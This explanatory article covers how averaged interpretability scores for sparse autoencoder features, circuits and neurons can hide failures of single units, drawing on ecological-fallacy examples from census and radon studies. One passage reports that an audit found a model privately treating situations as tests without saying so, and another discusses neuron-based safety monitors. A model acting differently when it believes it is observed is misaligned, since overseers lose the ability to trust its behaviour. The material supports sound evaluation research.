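# When average interpretability scores hide failures of single features and circuits

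## Interpretability scores and what they average over

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce an output. Much of it deals with language models, the networks behind chatbots. A large model has too many parts for anyone to check each one by hand, so researchers usually report how well they have explained it as a single number, often a mean over a thousand parts or a few thousand texts. That number can be high even when the explanation of one part is wrong. Readers need to know what the number averages over to tell when this happens and when it matters.

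### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer rewrites these lists, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. They encode information that later layers use, but a person looking at them sees only numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

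A neuron is the smallest part that most researchers try to explain. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines neurons as the hidden units of a network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The MLP is the part of each layer that works on one token position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. A neuron produces one number for each token.

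Networks would be easier to explain if every neuron represented one concept, but for years the evidence suggested that some represent several. The best-known example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they pack several unrelated concepts into each one.

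The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given a list of activations $x$, the SAE produces an approximation

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i$ is the strength of that direction at the current token, and $b$ is a constant. In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, training minimises the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Each learned direction is a feature, also called a latent, and a feature is active on a token when its strength is above zero.

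Suppose a feature is active when a user asks how to build a bomb and when a user asks for help with a phishing email. A researcher looks at a few such texts and labels the feature "harmful requests". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes features like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, found using a close relative of the SAE with 30 million features. Training produces only directions, without names. A person or a language model writes the description later, after seeing a sample of texts, so "harmful requests" is a hypothesis about the feature. It could be wrong because the feature is also active on harmless chemistry homework, or because the feature stays inactive when someone phrases a harmful request in an unusual way.

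Late in 2026 the case against neurons weakened. Cammarata now thinks most of them are understandable, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That figure summarizes many cases, so someone who depends on one neuron would still want to know whether it is among the exceptions. Averages over features have the same problem. From here on, a *unit* is the single thing a claim is about: one neuron, one feature, one circuit, or one circuit on one prompt.

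### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Refusing harmful requests is one such task. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. According to Lindsey and colleagues, features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features that make the model more likely to begin its answer with the "I" of "I apologize".

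Researchers test such accounts by ablation: they replace a component's activation with another value and see how the output changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the usual replacements as zero, random noise, the component's mean over many prompts, and its activation on another prompt. The last two remove only the information that varies between prompts and keep what the prompts share, such as the handling of ordinary grammar.

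In the running example, a researcher could give the model the bleach-and-ammonia request, swap in the value that the "harmful requests" feature takes on the bleach-only request, and see whether the refusal disappears. If it does, the feature helped cause the refusal on that prompt. To test a whole circuit, the researcher would usually ablate everything outside it instead. The share of the model's behaviour that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

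### Four families of score

A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to inspect manually, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated descriptions go wrong. Researchers therefore use automated scores, most of which belong to one of four families.

Explanation scores measure how well a feature's written description lets a language model predict when the feature is active. Karvonen and colleagues score 1,000 sampled features per SAE this way and average the results.

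Reconstruction error is the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. It equals 1 if the model predicts as well as it does with $x$, and 0 if it does no better than with zeros in place of the activations. SAEBench computes loss recovered on 3,200 stretches of text.

Measures of representational similarity compare two layers or networks on the same inputs and return one number for how similar their activation patterns are. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used measure, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so its score combines all inputs and neurons.

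Circuit faithfulness is usually a mean over many prompts for one task. The most studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The test prompts come from 15 sentence templates filled with different names, as Miller and colleagues describe.

| Family of score | What the number averages over | Single scores exist for | No single scores for |
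|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation scores | A sample of features, each tested on a few texts | Each sampled feature | Features outside the sample |
| Reconstruction error, loss recovered | Texts | Each text | Features |
| Similarity of representations | All inputs and all neurons jointly | Each pair of layers or networks | Neurons |
| Circuit faithfulness | Prompts for one task | Each prompt | Components inside the circuit |

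Any of these can be averaged again, over tasks or over repeated runs with new random choices. To show how scores change with dictionary size, Karvonen and colleagues average over all the SAEs of one type and size whose sparsity falls within a set range. Each point on their plot of explanation scores is therefore a mean over SAEs, where each SAE's score is already a mean over features.

### One bad feature in ten

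Take an invented SAE with ten features and an explanation score between 0 and 1 for each. Nine of them score 0.95. The tenth is "harmful requests", the one an auditor relies on, and it scores 0.10. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.95 + 0.10}{10} = 0.865.$$

Ten features that all scored 0.865 would have the same mean. A reader can correctly conclude from this mean that the descriptions are good on the whole, but would be wrong to conclude that the description "harmful requests" is good. That feature is a *unit-level failure*, a unit for which the claim suggested by the aggregate score is false. The auditor could send the model a dangerous request, see that the feature is inactive, and conclude that the model has not detected the danger, even though the description barely predicts when the feature is active. Judging a single feature by the mean resembles the ecological fallacy, which is concluding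 something about individuals from a relation observed only between groups.

Larger samples make the failure harder to notice. If 999 features score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the mean is 0.949. The bad feature may also be missing from the sample. SAEBench includes dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and a random sample of 1,000 from one of these has roughly a 1.5% chance of containing the auditor's feature.

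What a reader can do about this depends on whether scores for single units exist.

An average interpretability score can hide the failures of single features when a paper reports only the mean. For example, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which proposes SAEs that work on longer chunks of text, scores each of 1,000 features using four texts where the feature is active and four where it is not. It then reports the average, on a scale from 0 to 100, as the dictionary's score. The list of 1,000 individual scores would be enough to find the failures, although each score is coarse because it is based on only eight texts.

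Other measures are defined only for all the features together, so they have no per-feature scores to report. To compute loss recovered, researchers replace the activations with the complete sum $\hat{x}$, and no part of the result belongs to a single feature such as "harmful requests". A researcher could ablate that one feature and record how much worse the predictions get, but this would measure something different, and the effects of single ablations need not add up to the effect of replacing everything.

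Whether a score can be broken down depends on the unit. Loss recovered has a value for every text, so it can be broken down by kind of text, but not by feature. An experiment that measures circuit faithfulness also provides a breakdown by prompt, but not by component. *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals*, a LessWrong post that surveys eight common SAE metrics, covers both kinds of score. Sparsity, reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions are averages over texts, whereas scores based on descriptions or human ratings are calculated for each feature.

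### Who needs the unit and who needs the mean

Steering a model means raising or lowering the activation of a chosen feature to change the model's behavior, so it depends directly on that single feature. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, studied a model that picks wrong answers when an added sentence suggests the user will do something harmful with the right one. Someone who tried to restore the right answers by turning down one refusal feature would need that feature to do what its description suggests, regardless of how good the other features in the dictionary were.

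A monitor that watches chosen features or neurons for signs of trouble relies on single units. Monitoring is also becoming more urgent. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more important to inspect activations directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested selected neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training.

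In a safety audit, the unit can be even smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that describes activations in plain language during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Each case depends on whether the description of particular activations is correct, which is presumably why they checked their findings with independent methods. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that steering, circuit analysis and manual inspection often depend on choosing specific features, and a population average is of little use for that.

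A mean is the right kind of score for a developer comparing training methods, who wants to know which method gives better features on the whole. Two SAEs with different designs learn different dictionaries, so a "harmful requests" feature in one usually has no counterpart in the other, and no particular feature matters to the comparison. SAEBench was built for this kind of comparison and covers more than 200 SAEs.

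Comparing SAEs by their average scores works only if those averages are reliable. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard, but concludes that two of its metrics should not be used to evaluate SAEs and that others are noisier than the field had assumed. People also often steer with the SAE that has the best average score. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found that their ranking by interpretability score agreed only weakly with their ranking by usefulness for steering. A developer who picks an SAE by its interpretability score therefore has little evidence that it will be useful for steering, even before choosing a single feature.

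## What group-level statistics can and cannot say about individuals

Social scientists had to judge individuals from group figures long before anyone trained an SAE. A government publishes illiteracy by state or votes by precinct, and a researcher wants to know which people were illiterate or how they voted. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) explains that such figures have been called "ecological" since the late 1800s because they describe an environment, such as a geographic area. A mean explanation score is also a group figure, with features in place of people, so some of what statisticians have learned about areas and their residents applies to it.

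### Race, birthplace and literacy in the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used data on illiteracy in the United States to compare correlations for individuals with correlations between percentages for whole areas. He could calculate the individual correlations because the 1930 census had counted how many Black, white, immigrant and native-born people aged ten or over could not read and write.

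In the population, 16.3% of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white residents, and 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. Across individuals, illiteracy was positively correlated with being Black and with being an immigrant, but both correlations were small because most people in every category could read. The correlations between group percentages are very different from these individual correlations.

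| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The area figures exaggerate the relation between race and illiteracy and reverse the one between foreign birth and illiteracy. Someone who had only the state or division percentages would conclude that immigrants were less likely than others to be illiterate, when they were about three times as likely. The reversal occurs because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where few people of any origin were illiterate.

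Robinson traced the problem to the fact that an area's percentages for two traits do not determine how many people have both. New England had 6,702,000 residents aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The census counted about 4,000 people who were both, but the two percentages would have been the same if that number had been zero or 76,000. Many different individual correlations therefore fit the same area figures, and Robinson concluded that researchers could not substitute area-level correlations for individual ones.

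Selvin, not Robinson, coined the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958, and the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described the error in 1939, according to a passage by Hubert and Wainer quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011).

### Between groups and within groups

A short derivation shows why the two correlations can differ so much. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of some variable for person $i$ in group $j$, let $\bar{x}_j$ be the mean of that group, and let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of everyone. Each person's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

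$$x_{ij} - \bar{x} = (\bar{x}_j - \bar{x}) + (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j).$$

The first part is how far the group is from the overall mean, and the second is how far the person is from the group. A second variable $y$ splits in the same way. Multiply the two distances and average over all people. The mixed terms cancel, because distances from a group's own mean add up to zero within that group. What remains is

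$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = \text{Cov}_{\text{between}} + \text{Cov}_{\text{within}}.$$

Group means contain only the between-group part. Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a statement about correlations:

$$r = \eta_x \eta_y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\; r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation between group means (weighted by group size), $r_w$ is the correlation within groups, and $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that lies between groups. Robinson published the same equation solved for $r_e$.

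The equation explains the change of sign. For foreign birth, $r$ is 0.118 and $r_e$ is −0.619, so the between-group term is negative and the within-group term must be larger than 0.118 to offset it. Within the typical division, then, immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people, and the relation was stronger than in the country as a whole.

It also explains the size of the group correlations. Whether a person can read depends mostly on factors that differ between people in the same state. Averaging removes those differences and leaves a few points that lie close to a line. Averaging over larger areas removes more of them, which is why the correlation with race rises from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for divisions. Geographers call this dependence on the chosen areas the modifiable areal unit problem. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county data, gives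 an invented example in which two variables have a correlation of 0.998 between group means and −0.072 between individuals.

### Simpson's paradox

Combining groups can also reverse a comparison that holds within every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In a made-up example, a researcher tests the written descriptions of 1,000 features from each of two SAEs and counts how many pass. Some features are active on a single word and are easier to describe than others that are active on an abstract idea.

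| Descriptions that pass | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word features | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Abstract features | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All features | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

SAE A does better on both kinds of feature and worse overall, because 80% of its features are of the harder kind.

Which row to use depends on the question. A randomly chosen feature is more likely to have a correct description in SAE B, but an auditor who needs a feature for an abstract idea such as deception is better off with SAE A. The answer is less clear for a developer comparing training methods. If A's training method made its features more abstract, a comparison within each kind of feature leaves out that effect of the method.

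*When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) treats Simpson's paradox and Robinson's result as opposite directions of the same problem. In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within each group fails when the groups are combined. Robinson's result is that a relation between groups can fail for individuals. The paper illustrates this with smoking, which shortens lives even though countries where more people smoke can have longer life expectancies.

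### Radon and lung cancer

Epidemiologists often compare places because disease rates by county are easier to obtain than individual histories. The effect estimated from groups can differ from the effect on individuals, and epidemiologists call this difference ecological bias. *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes three sources of this bias, which Greenland and Morgenstern identified in 1989. First, the estimate may already be wrong within each group, as can happen in any study. Second, there may be confounding by group, where the risk among unexposed people varies across groups and is correlated with average exposure. Third, there may be effect modification by group, where the same exposure adds more risk in some groups than in others.

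The best-known dispute is over radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. Studies of underground miners show that it causes lung cancer. But Cohen compared average radon levels with lung cancer deaths in 1,601 US counties and reported, in *Test of the linear-NO threshold theory of radiation carcinogenesis*, that death rates fell as radon rose. The slope was about 20 standard deviations from the standard theory's prediction, with or without a correction for smoking. If the same relation held for individuals, low doses of radon would protect people, and removing it from homes would be a mistake.

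Puskin (2003), in *Smoking as a Confounder in Ecologic Correlations of Cancer Mortality Rates*, tested this using other cancers. Inhaled radon delivers almost no radiation to the mouth, so it cannot protect against oral cancer. Yet as county radon levels rose, deaths from oral cancer fell about as steeply as deaths from lung cancer, by roughly 8–10% for every 37 becquerels per cubic metre. Most other cancers strongly linked to smoking showed the same pattern. Cancers of the pancreas and bladder, which smoking increases only moderately, showed a weaker pattern, and cancers of the prostate, colon and breast showed none. The natural explanation is that people smoked less in counties with more radon, which is confounding by group.

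Cohen had tried to adjust for smoking with an estimate based partly on state cigarette sales. When Puskin adjusted for smoking with the same estimate, the slope for oral cancer in men moved only from −10.2% to −8.7%. An accurate estimate should have removed most of a slope that smoking had produced, so this one probably captured too little of the real differences in smoking.

Greenland and Robins offered another explanation in 1994, which Puskin also describes. Smoking and radon together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects. If smokers tend to live in homes with less radon than their non-smoking neighbours, a county's average overstates the exposure of the people most at risk. Cohen had calculated the effect of such correlations and judged it trivial. The inference would fail even if the county averages were accurate, because they leave out how smoking and radon combine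 within a county.

Darby, Deo and colleagues, in *A parallel analysis of individual and ecological data on residential radon*, analysed the same people from south-west England both as individuals and as groups. In the individual-level analysis, the risk of lung cancer was 12% higher at 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre than at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 27% higher. The group-level analysis was badly biased for one of the two counties studied unless it took account of whether people lived in urban or rural areas, which hardly mattered in the individual-level analysis. Most of the recommended remedies for ecological bias would not have identified this variable as a source of bias. The 12% alone is weak evidence of harm, but Chen and Moir (2013), in *A Look at the Grouping Effect on Population-level Risk Assessment*, report that pooled studies of homes find that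 radon raises the risk. They also found that Canadian provincial data can obscure even the effect of smoking.

Aggregation can turn a small bias into a large one. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, shows that confounding by group biases individual and group estimates in the same direction but biases the group estimate more, because averaging shrinks the spread in exposure while leaving the differences in background risk between groups intact. For a linear relation, the bias in the slope grows by a factor of $1/\eta_x^2$, where $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variation in exposure that lies between groups. If that share is a tenth, the bias is ten times as large as in an individual-level analysis that ignores the groups.

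A line can fit group data closely and still be wrong about individuals. Morgenstern reanalysed the sociologist Émile Durkheim's data on suicide in four groups of Prussian provinces, where a straight line relating the suicide rate to the proportion of Protestants explains 97% of the variance. Extending the line to populations with no Protestants and with only Protestants implies that Protestants killed themselves 7.6 times as often as others. Durkheim's figures for individuals give a ratio of about 2. One possible reason is that Catholics living as a minority in Protestant provinces had a higher suicide rate than Catholics elsewhere. The group data fit this explanation as well as they fit a 7.6-fold difference between Protestants and others, so they cannot be used to tell which is right.

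### What a mean rules out

Group totals limit what can be true of the individuals in the group. Duncan and Davis worked out these limits in 1953, in what statisticians call the method of bounds. In Robinson's figures for New England, 244,000 residents were illiterate and 76,000 were Black. Anywhere from none to all of the Black residents could have been illiterate, so the totals allow any rate from 0% to 100% for them. The remaining 168,000 to 244,000 illiterate residents must have been among the 6,626,000 white residents. Because this group was so much larger, the same totals limit its rate to between 2.5% and 3.7%. Its true rate was 3.6%.

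Much of the later work tries to narrow these ranges. King combined bounds with a statistical model because earlier methods could produce impossible results, such as −20% of African Americans voting. The method was meant partly for use in applying the Voting Rights Act. King still warns that no method will be exactly right every time, since the individual information is missing. More recently, *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* tested a refinement of the Duncan–Davis bounds on 8,430 datasets with known true answers. Such methods are still needed where individual data are unavailable. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) gives the example of health data that officials release only by census area to protect patients' privacy.

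The same reasoning applies to interpretability scores. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, the mean is $m$, and a share $p$ of the features score below some threshold $t$. The mean is highest when those features score just under $t$ and all the others score 1. Therefore

$$m \le p\,t + (1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \le \frac{1-m}{1-t}.$$

With a mean score of 0.84, the fraction $p$ of features that score below 0.5 is at most $0.16/0.5 = 0.32$. Random guessing gets about half the answers right on a test with equal numbers of texts where the feature is active and inactive, so nearly a third of the descriptions could be no better than guessing.

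| Mean score | Largest possible share below 0.5 | Largest possible share below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.84 | 32% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.1% |

These are worst cases, and the true share could be zero. The bound also covers only the features that went into the mean.

Knowing the standard deviation as well as the mean narrows the possible share of low-scoring features. If the scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, Cantelli's inequality limits the share at or below a threshold $t < m$ to $s^2/(s^2 + (m-t)^2)$. With a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.1, at most 8% of features can score 0.5 or less, compared with 32% when only the mean is known.

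A mean guarantees very little about any one feature. If $n$ features are scored from 0 to 1 and their mean is $m$, the lowest possible score for a single feature is $1 - n(1-m)$, or zero if that is negative. Ten features with a mean of 0.95 must each score at least 0.5. With 1,000 features, the mean must exceed 0.999 to rule out a score of zero for the feature an auditor cares about.

### Overuse of the fallacy

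Some epidemiologists think their field took Robinson's warning too far. Schwartz, in *The Fallacy of the Ecological Fallacy* (1994), accepts that group and individual correlations differ, but argues that the underlying problems are ordinary validity problems that individual-level studies also have. Puskin's explanation of the radon result supports this, since an unmeasured confounder such as smoking could also bias a study of individuals.

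A group-level result can also be right about individuals, though there is reason to check it. Studies of areas in Ukraine had linked radioactive iodine to thyroid cancer, but there was reason to doubt them because they used grouped doses and controlled poorly for confounding. A large study that followed individuals then found the same link. *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy* (Idrovo, 2011) uses this case to criticise the habit of assuming a fallacy whenever the data come from groups.

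A second objection is that looking only at individuals also causes errors. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census using a model that included both individuals and states. Differences in illiteracy between states remained large after they accounted for each state's mix of races and birthplaces. Illiteracy was higher, especially among Black residents, in states whose Jim Crow laws segregated education. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level associations with race and birthplace became considerably weaker. An analyst who saw only the individual correlation of 0.203 might have attributed to race an effect that was partly due to the schools a state provided. Subramanian and colleagues call this error the individualistic fallacy.

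The researchers who reanalyzed Robinson's work did not dispute his arithmetic. In a Harvard Medical School article about the reanalysis, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh says readers had stretched Robinson's warning into a rule that only individual-level data make sense. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* calls the resulting attitude "individualistic primacy", the belief that individual-level associations are inherently closer to the truth.

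Firebaugh's own example requires both group-level and individual data. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a larger share of the vote in regions with more Black residents, although surveys showed that Black voters were less likely to support him. White voters in those regions must therefore have been more likely to vote for him than white voters elsewhere. The regional figures alone would wrongly suggest that Black voters favored Wallace, and a survey that ignored where people lived would miss the regional difference among white voters.

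### Where the comparison with interpretability holds

Judging one feature by its dictionary's mean score is an example of the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of each part. This is a simpler mistake than the one Robinson described, because it involves only one variable, the score, and no correlation. The mean is still a reasonable forecast for a feature picked at random. But it is a poor basis for trusting the "harmful requests" feature, because an auditor picks that feature for its description, and features with that kind of description may be harder to describe correctly than most.

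The ecological fallacy in the strict sense requires two variables and several groups. For example, someone might argue that because SAEs with higher mean explanation scores are better for steering, features with higher explanation scores are also better for steering. The following invented scores show how this inference can fail. Each SAE has two features, and each cell gives a feature's explanation score followed by a score for how well steering with it works.

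| | First feature | Second feature | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4 |
| SAE B | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5 |
| SAE C | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 |

The correlation between the means is exactly 1. Within every SAE, however, the feature with the better description is worse for steering, so the within-group correlation is −1. In this table, 40% of the variance in each score lies between SAEs, so the equation for correlations gives $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2$ across the six features. C is the best choice for a developer comparing these SAEs, but a user steering with C would do better with the feature that has the lower explanation score.

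Most of the evidence on this question comes from comparisons between SAEs. Wang and colleagues, for example, ranked 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering utility, and found that the two rankings agreed weakly. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed. From this they infer that "more interpretable features generally translate into better steering utility". That may be true, but their result cannot establish it, because they compared whole SAEs and the claim is about individual features.

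Even the relation between SAEs may partly reflect a third variable, as the relation between radon and lung cancer did. The obvious candidate is sparsity, the number of features active on each token. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average coefficient fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The coefficient was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 for those with about 520. Each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, and the negative one could easily be due to chance, so they are better evidence that the overall coefficient hides variation than that the relation reverses.

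Unlike most users of census tables, who cannot interview the residents, interpretability researchers can often measure individual features. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues drew the 100 features they used for steering from 1,000 they had already scored, so a feature-by-feature analysis could use up to 9,000 pairs of scores. When a paper publishes only the mean, readers can fall back on bounds.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad and colleagues gave individual features two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes in the model's output. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively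 ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. Input scores differ from explanation scores, but both concern the text that activates a feature, so this result counts against assuming that a well-described feature will steer well.

Even when features are measured one at a time, the rest of the dictionary still matters. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers must amplify each feature to produce a fixed change in behaviour. This could be partly predicted from how many other features in the dictionary point in similar directions and how similar the closest ones are, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546. For SAEs trained on Qwen3-8B, the same measurements helped predict whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not how much amplification was needed for features that could steer it. A feature's neighbours therefore provide information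 about its usefulness for steering that may be missing from its own description and activating texts.

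## Average explanation scores across features

Of the four families of score, only explanation scores give each sampled feature its own number, so they are often the easiest place to find a bad feature. But a feature's score depends on the texts used to test it, and the usual tests contain few of the texts on which features fail. Many features are also never scored.

### How a description gets its score

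The method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 was given passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what they had in common, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be in a given passage. The better the predictions matched the real activations, the higher the score. Researchers later applied the procedure to SAE features, and Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that can handle millions of them.

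A typical run has five steps:

1. The researcher runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and records where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. For each feature, the researcher picks some of the texts that activate it, such as 40 extracts of 32 tokens each.
3. A language model called the explainer reads these extracts, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a description.
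4. A second language model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts the feature's activity on a set of test texts.
5. The researcher compares the predictions with the real activations to get the feature's score, and averages the scores of all the sampled features.

In step 2, the choice of texts to show the explainer already involves a compromise. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer that sees only the texts with the strongest activations tends to write a precise description that fits those texts but misses much of the feature's weaker activity. If it sees texts from every level of activation, the description can become too broad to mean much.

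Step 4 has several versions. In *simulation*, the original method, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole texts and picks out the ones that activate the feature. This takes less compute and is easier to do well on, because the scorer does not have to find the right token. In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the description. A description that names the right words but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Researchers report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy or as the probability that the scorer rates an activating example above a non-activating one.

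*Purity* works in the other direction. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have a language model judge which texts express the described concept. They then rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature and check whether the texts with the concept come first:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ texts in the ranking that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all the concept's texts that are in the top $j$. Suppose the description is "phishing" and the test has three phishing emails and a recipe. Purity is 0.92 if the recipe ranks third and 0.64 if it ranks first.

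A feature can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Puri and colleagues checked published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found many with high simulation scores and low purity. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had worse purity than the sample as a whole. Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity to the explainer, which its developers had trained on descriptions that scored well in simulation.

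### Clues in the test texts

A simulation score is a correlation over tokens that are grouped into test texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the equation splitting Robinson's correlation into parts between and within states therefore also splits this score into parts between and within texts. The usual test set mixes texts that strongly activate the feature with random texts, so a scorer can get a good correlation by identifying the active texts, even if it can't identify which tokens in them matter.

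Chen tested how well predictions can score without information about individual tokens, using 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had explained. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Giving every token the true average activation of its text yields 0.288, though no scorer could do this in practice because it requires the real activations. But the published files list each neuron's five most activating texts first, and a rule that treats those five texts as active scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule. The comparison shows only that a correlation of 0.160 is weak evidence that a description identifies the right tokens.

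Fuzzing tests can contain even stronger clues. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores examples cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. For 500 features of GPT-2, Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted, without using the description. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the descriptions. The 0.979 is approximate because Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the pipeline's code.

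The middle-token clue makes the average score less reliable, but it affects the ranking of features less. When Chen used one scorer on 49 features, the mean simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's extracts to 0.331 on natural text without the clue. The two sets of texts also differed in length and composition, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. The ranking stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.732. A mean of 0.84 on a test with this clue is therefore not evidence that the descriptions are good, although a feature near the bottom of the list is probably still worse described than one near the top.

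### Sensitivity

Even without these clues, a test would not show whether the feature is active on new texts of the kind it supposedly detects. The positive examples are texts already known to activate the feature, and the negative examples are mostly random texts on unrelated subjects. A "harmful requests" feature that is active on only half of all harmful requests can get a perfect score, because its description fits every text that activates it and few of the random texts contain a harmful request.

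One way to close the gap is to write new texts from the description and check whether they activate the feature. Puri and colleagues call this measure clarity. But when the feature stays inactive, either the description or the feature may be at fault. One feature in their study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt", so new sentences about belts do not activate it even though the feature works consistently. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the same criticism of explanation scores in general, which mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the feature.

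In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the problem by leaving out the description. They collect 15 extracts that activate a feature, each with ten tokens of context on either side of the active token. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new texts similar to the extracts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. From a random sample of 10,000 features, 2,061 met their conditions for testing. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the rest were spread across every level down to zero. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

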